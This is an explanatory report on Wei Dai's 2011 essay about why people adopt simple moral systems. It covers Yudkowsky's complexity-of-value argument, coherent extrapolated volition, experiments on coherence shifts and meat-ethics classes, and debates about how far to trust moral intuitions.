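# Wei Dai's "Why Do We Engage in Moral Simplification?"

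## What the post asks and what it proposes

"Why Do We Engage in Moral Simplification?" is a short essay by Wei Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer who also writes about ethics and decision theory. Dai published it on 14 February 2011 on LessWrong, a discussion site for essays on reasoning, philosophy and artificial intelligence. The essay describes how moral thinkers habitually look for a small set of principles that fits their strongest moral intuitions, then explain away or ignore the intuitions that do not fit. Dai asks why people find this natural, and suggests that it comes from a mental shortcut that works well elsewhere.

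A moral intuition here is a person's judgement, not derived from a theory, that something is right, wrong, good or bad. A moral system is a small set of principles that its followers expect to give the right answer in every case. Moral simplification means accepting a moral system that fits most of one's intuitions and setting aside the intuitions that don't fit.

Dai names three such systems but gives no test cases, so the ones used here are not from the post. Hedonism, as Dai uses the word, is the view that morality consists of maximising pleasure and minimising pain. It fits the intuition that leaving an injured dog to suffer is wrong, but it fits badly with most people's view that a man who dies happy, falsely believing that his wife and friends loved him, had a worse life than if they really had. Both lives contain the same amount of pleasure, so a hedonist has to call them equally good.

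Dai uses "utilitarianism" to mean the view that everyone should have equal weight in one's morality. (Textbook definitions add that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.) Utilitarianism fits the intuition that a stranger's pain matters no less because the stranger lives abroad, but it conflicts with the intuition that a father may save his own daughter from a fire before two children he has never met. Egoism, the view that morality consists of satisfying one's self-interest, fits the common intuition that it isn't wrong to keep both kidneys while strangers need one. But it conflicts with most people's belief that a driver who knocks down a cyclist on an empty road should stop, even if driving on would not harm the driver.

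None of the three fits all of Dai's own intuitions, though each explains many of them. Many people accept a theory despite counterexamples like these, rather than rejecting or repairing it, and the counterexamples then seem to lose their force. For example, someone who thought the father was plainly right to save his daughter feels less sure after becoming a utilitarian, and may eventually lose the intuition altogether. Adopting a moral theory thus appears to change the intuitions used to test it, whereas adopting a new theory of the planets doesn't change an astronomer's telescope readings. When a commenter doubted that anyone seriously adopts a simple moral system, Dai answered that people may not follow all of its conclusions, but their intuitions and actions do shift towards it.

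### Yudkowsky's complaint about simple goals

Dai's post takes up *Fake Utility Functions*, an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who later founded LessWrong, posted on the blog Overcoming Bias in December 2007. Yudkowsky worked on what he called Friendly AI, the problem of building a machine far more intelligent than people that would still do them good, and he kept meeting people who thought they had solved it. Each believed that everything would turn out fine once somebody programmed one simple goal into a superintelligence. In technical terms, they were proposing a simple utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome so that the machine steers towards the highest score.

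Yudkowsky took part of the blame. Years before, he had used the word "supergoal" for a machine's ultimate goal, with "super" meaning "parent", a goal from which other goals derive. Some readers took it to mean "greatest" and went looking for the single rule behind all of ethics. But a utility function can have any number of terms, and he argued that human values need a great many. A mother's love for her daughter is a value in its own right, not something she has worked out will serve a further end, and people have many other such values. Expecting human morality to reduce to a simple utility function, he said, is like expecting to compress a large computer file to 10 bits.

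Writers on AI safety call this thesis complexity of value. It holds that no simple rule, or handful of simple rules, can capture what humans care about. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake, starting with life, consciousness, activity, health and strength. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article from a reference site on AI alignment, lists some 25 more items after these and says the list is still incomplete. Omitting a value could be harmful. Yudkowsky's example is a superintelligence that wants everything for people that they want for themselves, except control over their own lives.

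In a passage of his essay that bears closely on Dai's question, Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants a superintelligence to maximise complexity. Asked what would become of mothers' love for their children, the person replies that the bond between parent and child is complex, so the machine would encourage it. Yudkowsky points out that a machine that maximised complexity would go on to look for something more complex still. He adds that the person has the justification backwards. Someone who valued only complexity would say that a mother's love is good because, and only as long as, it is complex. This person recommends complexity because it leads to love, which shows that love was the real value all along.

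Such a person has kept the intuition and fitted a bad argument to it. Yudkowsky mentions only in passing the people who go further and actually come to believe that the cherished thing is good only when it serves the principle. Dai's puzzle is mostly about them, and Dai replies to Yudkowsky that the tendency is much older than Friendly AI. Hedonism, utilitarianism and egoism won followers long before anyone planned a superintelligence, so an unlucky choice of word cannot explain why simple systems are attractive.

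### The pattern heuristic

Dai's explanation is a rule of thumb that the mind applies without much deliberation. Dai doesn't name it, so this report calls it "the pattern heuristic". A person notices, or is told, that most of their judgements on related matters fit a pattern and a few do not. The person concludes that the exceptions probably came from mistakes in thinking, rather than that the pattern is incomplete, and replaces them with new judgements worked out from the pattern.

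For example, a woman might think it wrong to beat a dog or frighten a child, and good to nurse a sick neighbour or cheer up a friend. She reads a hedonist and sees that pleasure and pain account for all four judgments. But she also thinks it would be wrong to break her promise to her dead father to look after his grave, though nobody alive would mind. This is a misfit intuition, because it conflicts with the system she is considering. Following the heuristic, she supposes that the feeling is a mistake, perhaps a habit of keeping promises to the living that she has misapplied to the dead. She applies hedonism instead and concludes that she may neglect the grave, because nobody would suffer.

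Dai says that the mind "regenerates" the judgement from the pattern, which would explain why people lose intuitions that don't fit the pattern rather than keeping and overruling them. The next time the woman consults her intuitions, all five fit, so hedonism looks better supported than when she first encountered it, although she has learned nothing new about promises.

Part of this heuristic will be familiar to philosophers. John Rawls proposed that people test moral views by adjusting principles and considered judgements until they agree, a state called reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. It permits people to give up a judgement that clashes with an otherwise appealing principle, which philosophers call biting the bullet, so the heuristic's basic move is not disreputable.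 But Rawls's method demands much more. People can revise either the principle or the judgement, and in the "wide" version that Rawls endorsed, they also weigh rival principles and the arguments for and against each. The heuristic needs only one pattern that fits well enough. Dai does not say how close the fit must be, or how a person decides which judgements are related.

### Area, and whether ethics has anything like it

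Dai gives an example where the heuristic works properly. People's guesses about which of two figures is bigger mostly agree with the figures' areas. Someone who learns this and then finds a few guesses that disagree with the computed areas will probably see good reason to change those guesses.

Suppose the figures are an upright strip, 1 cm wide and 8 cm tall, and a square with sides of 3 cm. The strip's area is 8 square centimetres and the square's is 9, but the strip can easily look bigger. In *Biases in the Perceived Area of Different Shapes*, Pisu, Mehraeen and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with 35 people in each. They showed two shapes side by side for one second and asked which had the larger area. In the fourth experiment, upright rectangles eight times as tall as they were wide looked 22% larger than squares of the same area. At that rate, the strip would look as if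 it had an area of about 9.8 square centimetres (8 × 1.22), which is larger than the square. The 22% is an average, and the first experiment found no statistically significant difference between the perceived areas of such rectangles and squares, so the pair will not fool everyone.

Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Area, not number, dominates estimates of visual quantities*, propose that people make these errors because they judge area by adding a figure's dimensions instead of multiplying them. A 10 × 10 square and a 5 × 20 rectangle both have an area of 100, but the sums are 20 and 25, so the rectangle should look larger. For the strip and the square above, the sums are 9 and 6. Pisu and colleagues find the adding rule incomplete, because people tend to see an upright strip as larger than the same strip lying down, even though the sum is the same. Their model combines six measures, including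 a shape's compactness and the width of its base, and accounts for 96% of the variation in perceived area across 22 combinations of shape and orientation.

This complicates Dai's example. People accept that the square is bigger than the strip because they can check area by means that do not depend on how big the figures look. Eight tiles of one square centimetre have the same area as the strip, and nine cover the square. If both figures are cut from one sheet of card, the square weighs more. If people only wanted the pattern that best fits their intuitions about size, they would correct area for shape and count the strip as bigger. A rough fit with intuition may first lead someone to the idea of area, but measurement justifies using area to overrule the intuitions that disagree.

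Another difference is that the strip may still look bigger after someone has counted the tiles and changed their judgment. If Dai is right, a moral intuition can fade completely, leaving nothing to remind the person that there was a conflict.

The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1998 that philosophical intuitions in general, which include those about ethics, have nothing like the tiles to be checked against. Irikefe sets out the argument in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*. Galileo's opponents could fairly ask whether his telescope had produced the mountains he saw on the Moon, and the proper response was to point it at things of known size and shape and see how it distorted them. Cummins held that nobody can check an intuition this way. Experts' intuitions can't serve as the standard because they need the same check. A finished theory of the subject could, but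 anyone who had one would no longer need intuitions.

Irikefe objects that eyesight would fail so strict a test. An eye doctor checks a patient's vision against a chart, but relies on her own vision to do it, and whoever checked hers relied on theirs. Since people plainly do learn things by looking, Irikefe concludes that Cummins asks too much and argues that philosophers can use a less demanding kind of check. This is a fair defence of trusting intuitions at all, but it is less help to someone who wants to correct one. Sight, counting and weighing can all be used to check the strip and the square, and when they agree, they are unlikely to have all gone wrong in the same way. It is hard to name a second and third way of checking the question of the promise that do not rely on somebody's moral judgement.

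There may also be no moral facts for intuitions to measure. Zhao argues in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* that overriding intuitions for the sake of a simpler theory makes most sense if there are moral facts, even ones that depend on human minds, because the simpler theory may then match those facts better than the intuitions do. If there are none, it is unclear what the woman's feeling about the grave could be wrong about, and the heuristic's usual justification for discarding it no longer applies.

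### How much Dai claims

The only bad consequence Dai names concerns coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal for what a superintelligence should do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. CEV extends this reasoning to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and were more the people they wish to be, wherever those wishes agree. In Arbital's example, the AI should protect people from a machine that turned them into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that, but it should leave pizza toppings alone, because people would go on disagreeing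 about them.

CEV works only to the extent that people's considered wishes converge. Dai suspects that the pattern heuristic makes them diverge, since people who start with different intuitions, or who encounter the moral systems in a different order, may settle on different ones. Dai calls this "another piece of bad news" for CEV, unless stronger influences make people's moral reasoning converge.

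Dai does not claim that simplification is always a mistake, and the post's example of area is a case where it is not. When a commenter asked how anyone could be sure that such a useful heuristic was wrong to use in ethics, Dai admitted to not being sure. The post also contains no evidence that the heuristic exists. Dai puts it forward as an idea, supported by one analogy and by its ability to explain why some LessWrong members became utilitarians and others egoists. Readers suggested other explanations, including the wish to win allies and a taste, picked up from science, for short theories. Several of these would also lead people to profess a simple system and disregard the cases it does not fit, so the outward behaviour would be much the same.

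## Finding out why a simple theory appeals

Suppose a woman has been reading about utilitarianism and finds it more convincing every week. She wants to know whether she is learning something about ethics or is attracted to the theory for some other reason. Readers who replied to Dai in 2011 suggested several explanations besides the pattern heuristic, and each predicts something different about her life after she becomes a utilitarian.

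If Dai is right, the intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism should weaken, including those she never discusses with anyone, and some of her conduct should change too. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, describe several intuitions she could check. Most people feel a stronger duty to rescue a child drowning in front of them than a child in a poor country, and they regard large gifts to strangers as generous rather than required. Most also think it wrong to push a big man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. In one study, 31% approved of pushing him by hand, but 59% approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. A utilitarian should see no difference, since one person dies and five live either way. If the woman writes down how wrong each choice seems to her now, and again a year after adopting the theory, she can see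 whether her intuitions have moved closer to it.

### Winning arguments and allies

One commenter expected little to change, because they thought people keep their old, complicated motives and merely profess a simple system to help them argue against enemies and make allies. They called this the "Hansonian" answer, after Robin Hanson, an economist who explains much of human behaviour as an effort to impress other people. They argued that every simple system demands extreme behaviour if followed to its logical conclusion, so they did not believe people who claimed to have adopted one in earnest. Caviola and Greene observe that few people give away all the money they don't need, donate a spare kidney to a stranger or become vegan, but this describes people in general, and the commenter offered no figures for professed utilitarians.

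When Dai replied that intuitions and actions do shift towards an adopted system, the commenter agreed but thought the shift was small. They added that causation may run the other way, since people sometimes change their professed morality to justify what they already want to do. For instance, a man who has stopped visiting his elderly parents might then find egoism persuasive.

Dai then suggested thinking of a person as a group of agents with different values, of which the conscious self is one. Dai argued that adopting a moral system changes the conscious self's values a great deal but changes conduct less, because the conscious self controls only a small part of what a person does. For example, someone may overeat while sincerely wishing to stop, and a pill that gave them control over their appetite would bring their eating into line with that wish. Another commenter said they had always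 been too selfish and lazy to make a good utilitarian, but that a year earlier they would have accepted an offer to become one and would have built a utilitarian AI given the chance.

If Dai is right about this, the woman's daily habits are a poor test of her sincerity. A better test is a decision she can make once, in a calm moment, without anyone hearing about it, such as filling in a form to send a tenth of her next pay rise to charity anonymously. If she argues for giving at dinner parties but keeps finding reasons not to fill in the form, the signalling explanation looks likely. If she fills it in and still buys expensive shoes, she looks more like Dai's overeater.

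### Other attractions of a short rule

Another commenter thought that people compress their moral intuitions for practical reasons, knowing that they lose something. A rule helps a person stay consistent across moods, so that a driver who believes in not harming people still believes it when another car cuts him off. It also helps people instruct others who act for them and gives groups such as companies something to agree on. For example, the head of a charity might tell her staff to fund whatever saves the most lives per pound, although she would make an exception for the hospice that nursed her mother. She leaves the exception out because a full list of her exceptions would be long and hard to apply. If the pattern heuristic were the explanation, she would come to see her feeling about the hospice as a mistake. If her reasons were practical, she would keep the feeling and know that the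 rule omits it. She can check which explanation fits by asking what she would do if she had plenty of time and didn't have to explain the decision to anyone.

A related motive is fear of clever arguments. One reader suspected that a good enough arguer could convince them of anything, and wanted a consistent system as protection. Simple systems at least look consistent. The reader said a complicated system would do just as well if it were consistent, but they had never seen one. Someone with this motive should lose interest in simplicity once they find a consistent complicated theory. The pattern heuristic, by contrast, gives no reason to look for one. Another reader doubted that a theory offers much protection, and was more afraid of people with a moral philosophy than of people who judge by instinct, because a manipulator can exploit the theory.

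A former believer in simple morality gave a more philosophical reason. They had thought that morality must be fundamental, something that every sufficiently intelligent being would recognise. A long list of values seemed arbitrary, whereas a short principle could be part of the structure of the universe. On this account, the wish for a simple theory comes before any particular theory, and before the person has checked how well one fits. It should also disappear when the belief behind it does, as it apparently did for this commenter. The pattern heuristic could operate in someone with no opinion about the universe at all. The woman might therefore imagine learning that human morality is entirely a product of evolution and upbringing, and ask herself whether she would still want a single principle. (Whether a theory's simplicity is any evidence of its truth is a separate matter.)

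Two readers blamed education. One, who admitted to having only weak evidence, traced the taste for short theories to Greek philosophy and to Euclid, who derived geometry from a few axioms. This reader claimed that people with little or no Western schooling are much less bothered by a morality that can't be reduced to a few principles. The other thought that people had seen simple theories succeed in the hard sciences and copied the method elsewhere, including in theories of history. Someone objected that the Ten Commandments are simple too, but got the reply that hardly anyone ever took them for the whole of morality. If education is the cause, people who like one-principle ethics should also like one-cause explanations of the Roman Empire's fall, and this taste should grow with scientific training. A general habit of mind like the one Dai describes, by contrast, should appear even in people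 who never went to school. None of the commenters had data on this, and the woman can learn only a little from her own case, by recalling whether her taste for short theories began in a physics class.

One commenter suggested wishful thinking, since life would be easier if people knew what they were doing. Another made a similar point using the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who finds several separate concerns in people's moral intuitions, including fairness, loyalty, purity and respect for authority. The commenter said that these conflict and nobody can reconcile them, so people settle on one overriding aim, such as making the world a better place. A wish for relief should make a theory most attractive after a painful decision, whereas the pattern heuristic should work equally well at any time. The wish for relief should also affect which intuitions people give up. Utilitarianism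 threatens both the woman's sense that she owes her difficult brother something and her sense that she has earned her holidays. If she has dropped only the first, convenience explains more than fit does.

### Keeping an intuition for a new reason

One reader accepted much of Dai's analysis but thought that people reclassify their misfit intuitions more often than they discard them. Someone who can no longer defend loyalty as good in itself makes up a story about how it is useful for something else, or calls it a leftover from the conditions in which humans evolved. Caviola and Greene treat the footbridge case similarly. They attribute the aversion to pushing the man to emotional learning and call it generally good, because violence is almost always bad. A utilitarian who accepts this can still feel horrified at the thought of pushing him, and even be glad to feel that way.

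The woman can tell regeneration from reclassification by whether pushing the man still seems wrong. It should no longer seem wrong if her mind has replaced the old judgement with one worked out from utilitarianism, but it should seem as wrong as ever if she has only found a new reason for the old judgement. She can also test a case where the new reason doesn't apply. If she now says that keeping secrets is good only because it preserves trust, she can imagine repeating a secret told to her by a friend who has since died, when nobody could ever find out. If this still seems like a betrayal, she has kept the intuition and changed only its label, much like Yudkowsky's admirer of complexity, who really valued love.

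The same reader doubted that conduct could settle much, arguing that a utilitarian who often fails to live up to the theory behaves much like an egoist who often fails to notice what he could get away with. That is a reason to record intuitions as well as conduct. There is some experimental evidence about how much each changes.

### How judgements move to fit a verdict

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, tested whether people adjust their reasons to fit a conclusion they are still forming. They gave students at the University of California, Los Angeles, a fictional lawsuit. An investor, Smith, had posted a pessimistic message about a software company, Quest, on an electronic bulletin board. Quest's share price collapsed, and the company went bankrupt and sued him for libel. The two sides disagreed on six points, such as whether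 Smith acted out of spite and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not.

Before the students heard about the case, they rated similar claims in unrelated settings, on a scale from −5 to 5. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the claims again. The main analysis covers 48 students, of whom 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. Average support for Quest's side of the six points was close to neutral at first, at 0.37 among those who later decided for Quest and −0.20 among those who later decided for Smith. Afterwards the averages were 1.42 and −1.56. Ratings on all six points moved towards the verdict, although the students had learned nothing that made the newspaper comparison, for example, any better. Three-quarters of the students rated their confidence in their verdict at 4 or 5 out of 5.

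The students' views on the six points also became more consistent with each other and with the verdict. Of the 21 possible pairs among the points and the verdict, the number with a statistically significant positive correlation rose from two at first to 20 after the verdict. Holyoak and Simon also asked half of these students for an extra set of ratings when they had stated only a preliminary leaning and still expected more information. Most of the shift had already happened by then, so the students were not just defending a decision they had already made. Simon (2004) describes another experiment by the pair, in which some students received information that favoured one side on a single point. Their views on the other points moved towards the same side, even when those points had little or nothing to do with the information.

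This resembles what Dai describes, because a judgement changed to fit the others without any new evidence about its own subject. It is also hard to explain as signalling, since the students had no allies to win. But Quest's case was no simpler than Smith's. The experiments therefore help to explain why people's intuitions change to fit a theory they already lean towards, but not why people lean towards simple theories. A belief that morality is fundamental, or a taste for simple theories picked up in physics, could start the process, and the pull towards coherence could then bring other intuitions into agreement with the theory.

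It is also unclear whether strong moral intuitions would shift as easily. The students began with mild or mixed opinions about a deliberately ambiguous dispute, and they had to choose a side. Horror at pushing a man to his death is a stronger starting point, and people don't have to choose quickly between utilitarianism and egoism. The shifts may be easy to reverse, too. In *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, a later study that used a legal case, people who changed their preferred verdict changed their view of the facts to match.

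The woman has a good reason to write her intuitions down, because a convert who says she always thought as she does now may be wrong about her own past. In Holyoak and Simon's second experiment, nineteen students made the first ratings, judged the case a week later and, after another week, tried to recall their original answers. Those who had sided with Smith remembered favouring Smith's side much more than they had, with an average of −1.32 when the true figure was −0.30. Quest's supporters remembered their average almost exactly, but with so few students the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

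### A class on eating meat

Conduct is harder to study. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found only four usable studies, two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of student donations. They suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect, but they were too few to settle the question. Later research found, as the signalling commenter would have expected, that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong, yet reported eating it about as often.

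Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, disagreed about what their experiment would find. Cokelet and Singer expected a class on the ethics of eating meat to reduce how much meat students bought, and Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change. They divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article arguing that eating meat is wrong and discussed it for 50 minutes, with the option of watching a video that included footage of factory farms. The other group did the same with material on giving to charity.

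The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. In the meat group, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the charity group it stayed at 52%. In a questionnaire about a week after the class, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the finding that the change in purchases showed no sign of a rebound in the two months of data.

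So a moral argument, or at least a class about one, can change what people do as well as what they say. This counts against the strong claim that people go on acting from their old motives, though a fall of seven percentage points also fits the commenter's later position that conduct shifts only a little. The result is much weaker evidence about whole moral systems. The students considered one practice, and nobody asked whether the class had changed their views on other moral questions, such as promises or trolley problems. Even a student who gave up burgers need not have discarded any intuition, since she may always have thought cruelty to animals wrong without connecting it to eating meat.

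The cause of the change is also uncertain. The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and all those who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, as some told their students. The students may have changed what they bought because of the argument, the video or a wish to be like an admired teacher. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the work with 730 students and again found that students ate less meat. All of them read the same article, and half saw the video. The students were also invited to pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. According to Faunalytics' *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, a summary by a research group for animal advocates, 39% took the pledge, but the share ranged from none in some discussion groups to 81% in another. The teaching assistants thought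 that social pressure was probably part of the reason.

### Dai's later view

Dai has since moved closer to the view of the commenter who blamed signalling. In "Morality is Scary" (2021) and in recent forum comments, Dai treats morality as largely a status game, in which people gain standing by displaying the values their group admires. Dai doesn't claim to be exempt, writing that people on LessWrong win status through careful and sceptical inquiry, and that many of Dai's own early posts pointed out where Yudkowsky had not been careful enough.

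Competing for status can change how people act, although the commenter thought signalling mostly doesn't. If a group admires people who give up meat, giving it up earns more respect than talking about it, so someone who wants that respect may change both their diet and their opinions. The meat study is therefore evidence that the students weren't just talking, but it isn't evidence against status as a motive, particularly since students usually eat where others can see them.

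One forum reader complained that writers on LessWrong seldom define status, so the word can explain anything. The complaint is fair unless the status explanation rules something out in advance. It could predict that people's moral views will follow those of the people around them, so the woman's utilitarianism will fade if she moves among people who find it ridiculous. The pattern heuristic predicts that it will last, because her intuitions now fit it. Asking her about her motives would be less informative because, as Dai points out, admitting that you hold a value for status lowers your status.

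## Deciding whether to give up an intuition that does not fit

Suppose the woman has worked out that utilitarianism appeals to her because she picked up a taste for short theories in a physics class. That taste could still have led her to a true theory by luck, so she has to decide what to do about the intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism. For example, she thinks she should lend her difficult brother £500 for his rent rather than give it to a stranger who needs it slightly more. A utilitarian would give it to the stranger. Whether she should drop her intuition depends partly on how often intuitions like it are mistaken.

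### How error-prone are moral intuitions?

Hanson argues in *Minimal Morality* that the less people trust their moral intuitions, the simpler their principles should be. He compares choosing principles to drawing a curve through points on a graph, where the points are intuitions and the curve is the principles. For example, parents might plot their daughter's height every month. If a nurse measures her carefully, a bump in the graph is probably a growth spurt, and the curve should follow it. If the parents use a cloth tape while the girl wriggles, the bump is more likely to be a bad measurement, and they should draw a smoother curve that ignores it.

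Hanson thinks moral intuitions are very noisy, because they change with the wording of a question and differ widely between people and cultures. So he looks for the simplest pattern in them, and finds that it is usually good for people to get what they want if nobody else minds. For example, someone who drops a pencil should pick it up, and someone bored by a magazine article should skip to the next. This leads him to a view close to preference utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by how well they satisfy people's preferences. In a comment on the economics site Econlib (2009), he said he isn't very confident in the general rule, but is even less confident in most intuitions about particular cases.

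One reader objected that picking up a pencil is not a moral matter, so it is an odd basis for a moral principle. The example also doesn't show how to weigh one person's wants against another's. The woman needs to know this because her brother and the stranger both want the £500.

Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, had already set out the comparison in more detail. A person scores a set of principles by multiplying how plausible it seemed before she considered any cases by how probable her actual intuitions would be if it were true. That probability depends on how often she expects her intuitions to be wrong. She will end up close to her intuitions if she expects few errors, and close to the principles she first found plausible if she expects many. Two people with the same intuitions can therefore reach different theories without either making a mistake in reasoning.

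Hanson also lists two signs that an intuition is unreliable. One is an accidental origin. Someone who learned that experimenters had chosen her moral intuitions at random would trust them less. The other is a hidden bias towards oneself or one's group, as when slaveholders sincerely believed that the people they enslaved could not cope with freedom. Openly favouring one's family is not in itself a sign of error. The woman's intuition passes this test if she says she should help her brother because he is her brother. But she should be suspicious if her reason is that he would spend the money more wisely than a stranger, when he never has.

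These tests give her a reason to doubt an intuition besides its failure to fit, which is the only reason under the pattern heuristic. Hanson's approach also lets her distrust intuitions on one subject, such as health care, and simplify mostly there. He wrote that expecting more error "might, but need not" lead people all the way to a theory as simple as utilitarianism.

### Judging by similar cases

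Yudkowsky replied to Hanson in "Nonparametric Ethics" (2009). He granted that a simple curve can give better predictions even when the truth is complicated, because noise distorts it less. But he thought people have enough moral intuitions to support something more complicated than a few short sentences. Insisting on a straight line when you have a thousand points, even noisy ones, throws information away. He also feared that people who reduced morality to four commandments would need elaborate excuses to get acceptable answers out of them, and would make their mistakes in the excuses instead.

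His alternative comes from nonparametric statistics. For example, an estate agent can price a house by averaging the prices of the ten most similar houses sold recently. This method assumes that similar houses fetch similar prices, but it doesn't assume any particular relationship between, say, floor area and price. Yudkowsky thought that equality before the law works similarly. Judges who fitted every verdict to the individual would tend to favour their friends, so societies write laws, which can be long and complicated, and apply them alike to similar cases.

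The woman could ask what she would think of a colleague who lent rent money to his sister, or a neighbour who helped a cousin before a stranger. If she approves in nearly every case, her intuition about her own brother is probably not a fluke, even if she can't state a principle that explains it. But if people in general overrate duties to relatives, her judgments of these cases will all be biased in the same direction, and averaging them won't remove the bias.

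Hanson answered that this method requires simplification too. If a billion noisy points contain as much information as a thousand clear ones, a formula should have about a thousand adjustable numbers, and someone using similar cases should average about a million cases at a time. If the billion points contain only as much information as ten clear ones, the formula should have ten numbers and the average should cover a hundred million cases. With either method, a person who distrusts her intuitions has to ignore fine distinctions. Hanson preferred formulas because people can remember them and check whether others are following them, which matters when they enforce moral rules on each other. Yudkowsky agreed that a straight line is the right fit for twenty points that nearly form one. They differed mainly over how much reliable moral evidence people have, which neither had measured.

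Dai pointed out in the comments that comparing similar cases fails when no known case is similar. A real estate agent whose records cover only inland houses can't use them to price a house on a crumbling cliff. Ethics may have cases like this. For instance, if a machine could copy a person a thousand times, it is unclear whether every copy should get a vote. Yudkowsky accepted that predicting something unlike anything seen before requires understanding what produces the data.

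But simple formulas can fail in such cases too, and with less warning. A girl who is 138 cm tall at ten and growing 6 cm a year would be 258 cm tall at thirty if she kept growing at that rate. A utilitarian can give a definite answer about the copies' welfare, but only by assuming that the pattern in familiar cases continues into very unfamiliar ones.

### Is there a moral truth to be wrong about?

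Another of Hanson's readers pointed out that intuitions can have an error rate only if there are right answers. If there are, Zhao has an argument for accepting a worse fit for the sake of simplicity.

The argument resembles a teacher's reasoning about two identical essays. She concludes that the students worked together, because identical essays are likely if they did and almost impossible if they didn't. Suppose that injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return a kindness are all wrong. A pluralist thinks these are separate duties with no deeper explanation. If each of n possible duties might or might not hold, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of moral facts. For someone who thinks that a single feature, such as causing suffering, makes acts wrong, there are only m possible sets, where m is the number of candidates for that feature.

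With 20 possible duties and 20 candidate features, the pluralist view allows 1,048,576 combinations of duties, while the single-feature view allows only 20 possibilities. If one of the 20 features fits all the facts, and the two views seemed equally plausible beforehand, the single-feature view is about 52,000 times as likely to be true as the pluralist view.

Moral theories disagree with some of people's judgements, which are themselves sometimes wrong. The numbers in this example are invented and are not Zhao's. Suppose the woman makes 20 yes-or-no judgements about whether different kinds of act are wrong, and the best of 20 single-feature theories disagrees with four of them. If each judgement has a 20% chance of being wrong, that theory gives her exact set of answers a probability of 0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴, or about 0.000045. Any of the 20 features might have been the right one, so we divide by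 20 and get about 0.00000225. If pluralism makes every set of duties equally likely, it gives her answers a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, or about 0.00000095. The evidence therefore favours the single-feature view by about 2.4 to 1.

If each judgement has only a 5% chance of being wrong, the same calculation favours pluralism by about 7 to 1. At an error rate of 10%, the two views are roughly even. So the error rate, which nobody knows, determines whether the four misfits are a good reason to reject a simple theory or can be tolerated.

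The calculation gives both views equal starting odds and leaves out the other 19 features, assuming they fit much worse. It also treats errors as independent. If the four misfits all concern relatives and came from one bias, they count against the simple theory more like one error than four.

The assumption about pluralism matters most, and a pluralist would reject it. Few pluralists think there was ever only a 50% chance that breaking promises would turn out to be wrong. Suppose that, before consulting her own judgements, a pluralist had expected each of the woman's 20 answers with 60% confidence instead of 50%. Pluralism would then be ahead by about 16 to 1, even with an error rate of 20%. Much of the apparent advantage of simplicity comes from assuming that pluralists have no idea what to expect.

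The British philosopher W. D. Ross argued in his 1930 chapter *What Makes Right Actions Right* that it matters more for a theory to fit the facts than to be simple. Suppose a man who has promised to meet a friend comes across a road accident. Kant's view, as Ross describes it, is that the promise always comes first, while G. E. Moore would tell the man to do whatever produces the most good. Ross thought the man should usually stop to help, but that his promise still counts for something in itself.

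W. D. Ross regarded the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people as the data of ethics, much as sense perceptions are the data of a natural science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*. But scientists throw out some readings, and educated people have sincerely defended slavery. Ross's confidence in such convictions is easier to share when they are about promises than when they benefit the people who hold them.

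Zhao uses Ross to show that believing in moral facts doesn't commit anyone to simple theories. Ross thought the basic duties were self-evident, so he kept them all. Michael Huemer, who also believes in moral facts, is willing to give up many more intuitions because he thinks bias and the wording of questions often distort them. The decision also depends on how simple people expect the moral truth to be. Those who think ethics describes part of the natural world may expect simplicity because much of nature is simple, but there is less reason to expect it if ethics describes a separate realm.

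### Reasons that do not depend on moral facts

Anti-realists, who deny that there are moral facts, can't use the argument from probability. Zhao considers other reasons they might give for preferring a simpler theory. One is convenience, but people make most everyday moral judgements quickly and without a theory, while a utilitarian may have to work out the consequences of dozens of options. It is also unclear how much fit with intuitions anyone should give up for convenience.

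Another possible reason is fairness. Shelly Kagan, a philosopher who defends a view close to utilitarianism, rejects "dangling distinctions", moral distinctions without a more general one to explain them. A slaveholder might find that skin colour predicts his intuitions about whom to help, but that doesn't justify relying on skin colour. Zhao replies that most people, after reflection, still accept the distinction between a friend and a stranger without asking for a deeper one. Every theory also has to leave some distinction unexplained, and in Kagan's it is the one between producing the most good and producing less.

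A person might simply like tidy theories. Zhao thinks this is a poor basis for blaming other people, because they may not share the taste. It would be like insisting that your friends watch a film when they all want to go to the park. Zhao concludes that anti-realists can still repair small inconsistencies, but may have no good reason to discard many intuitions for the sake of a theory.

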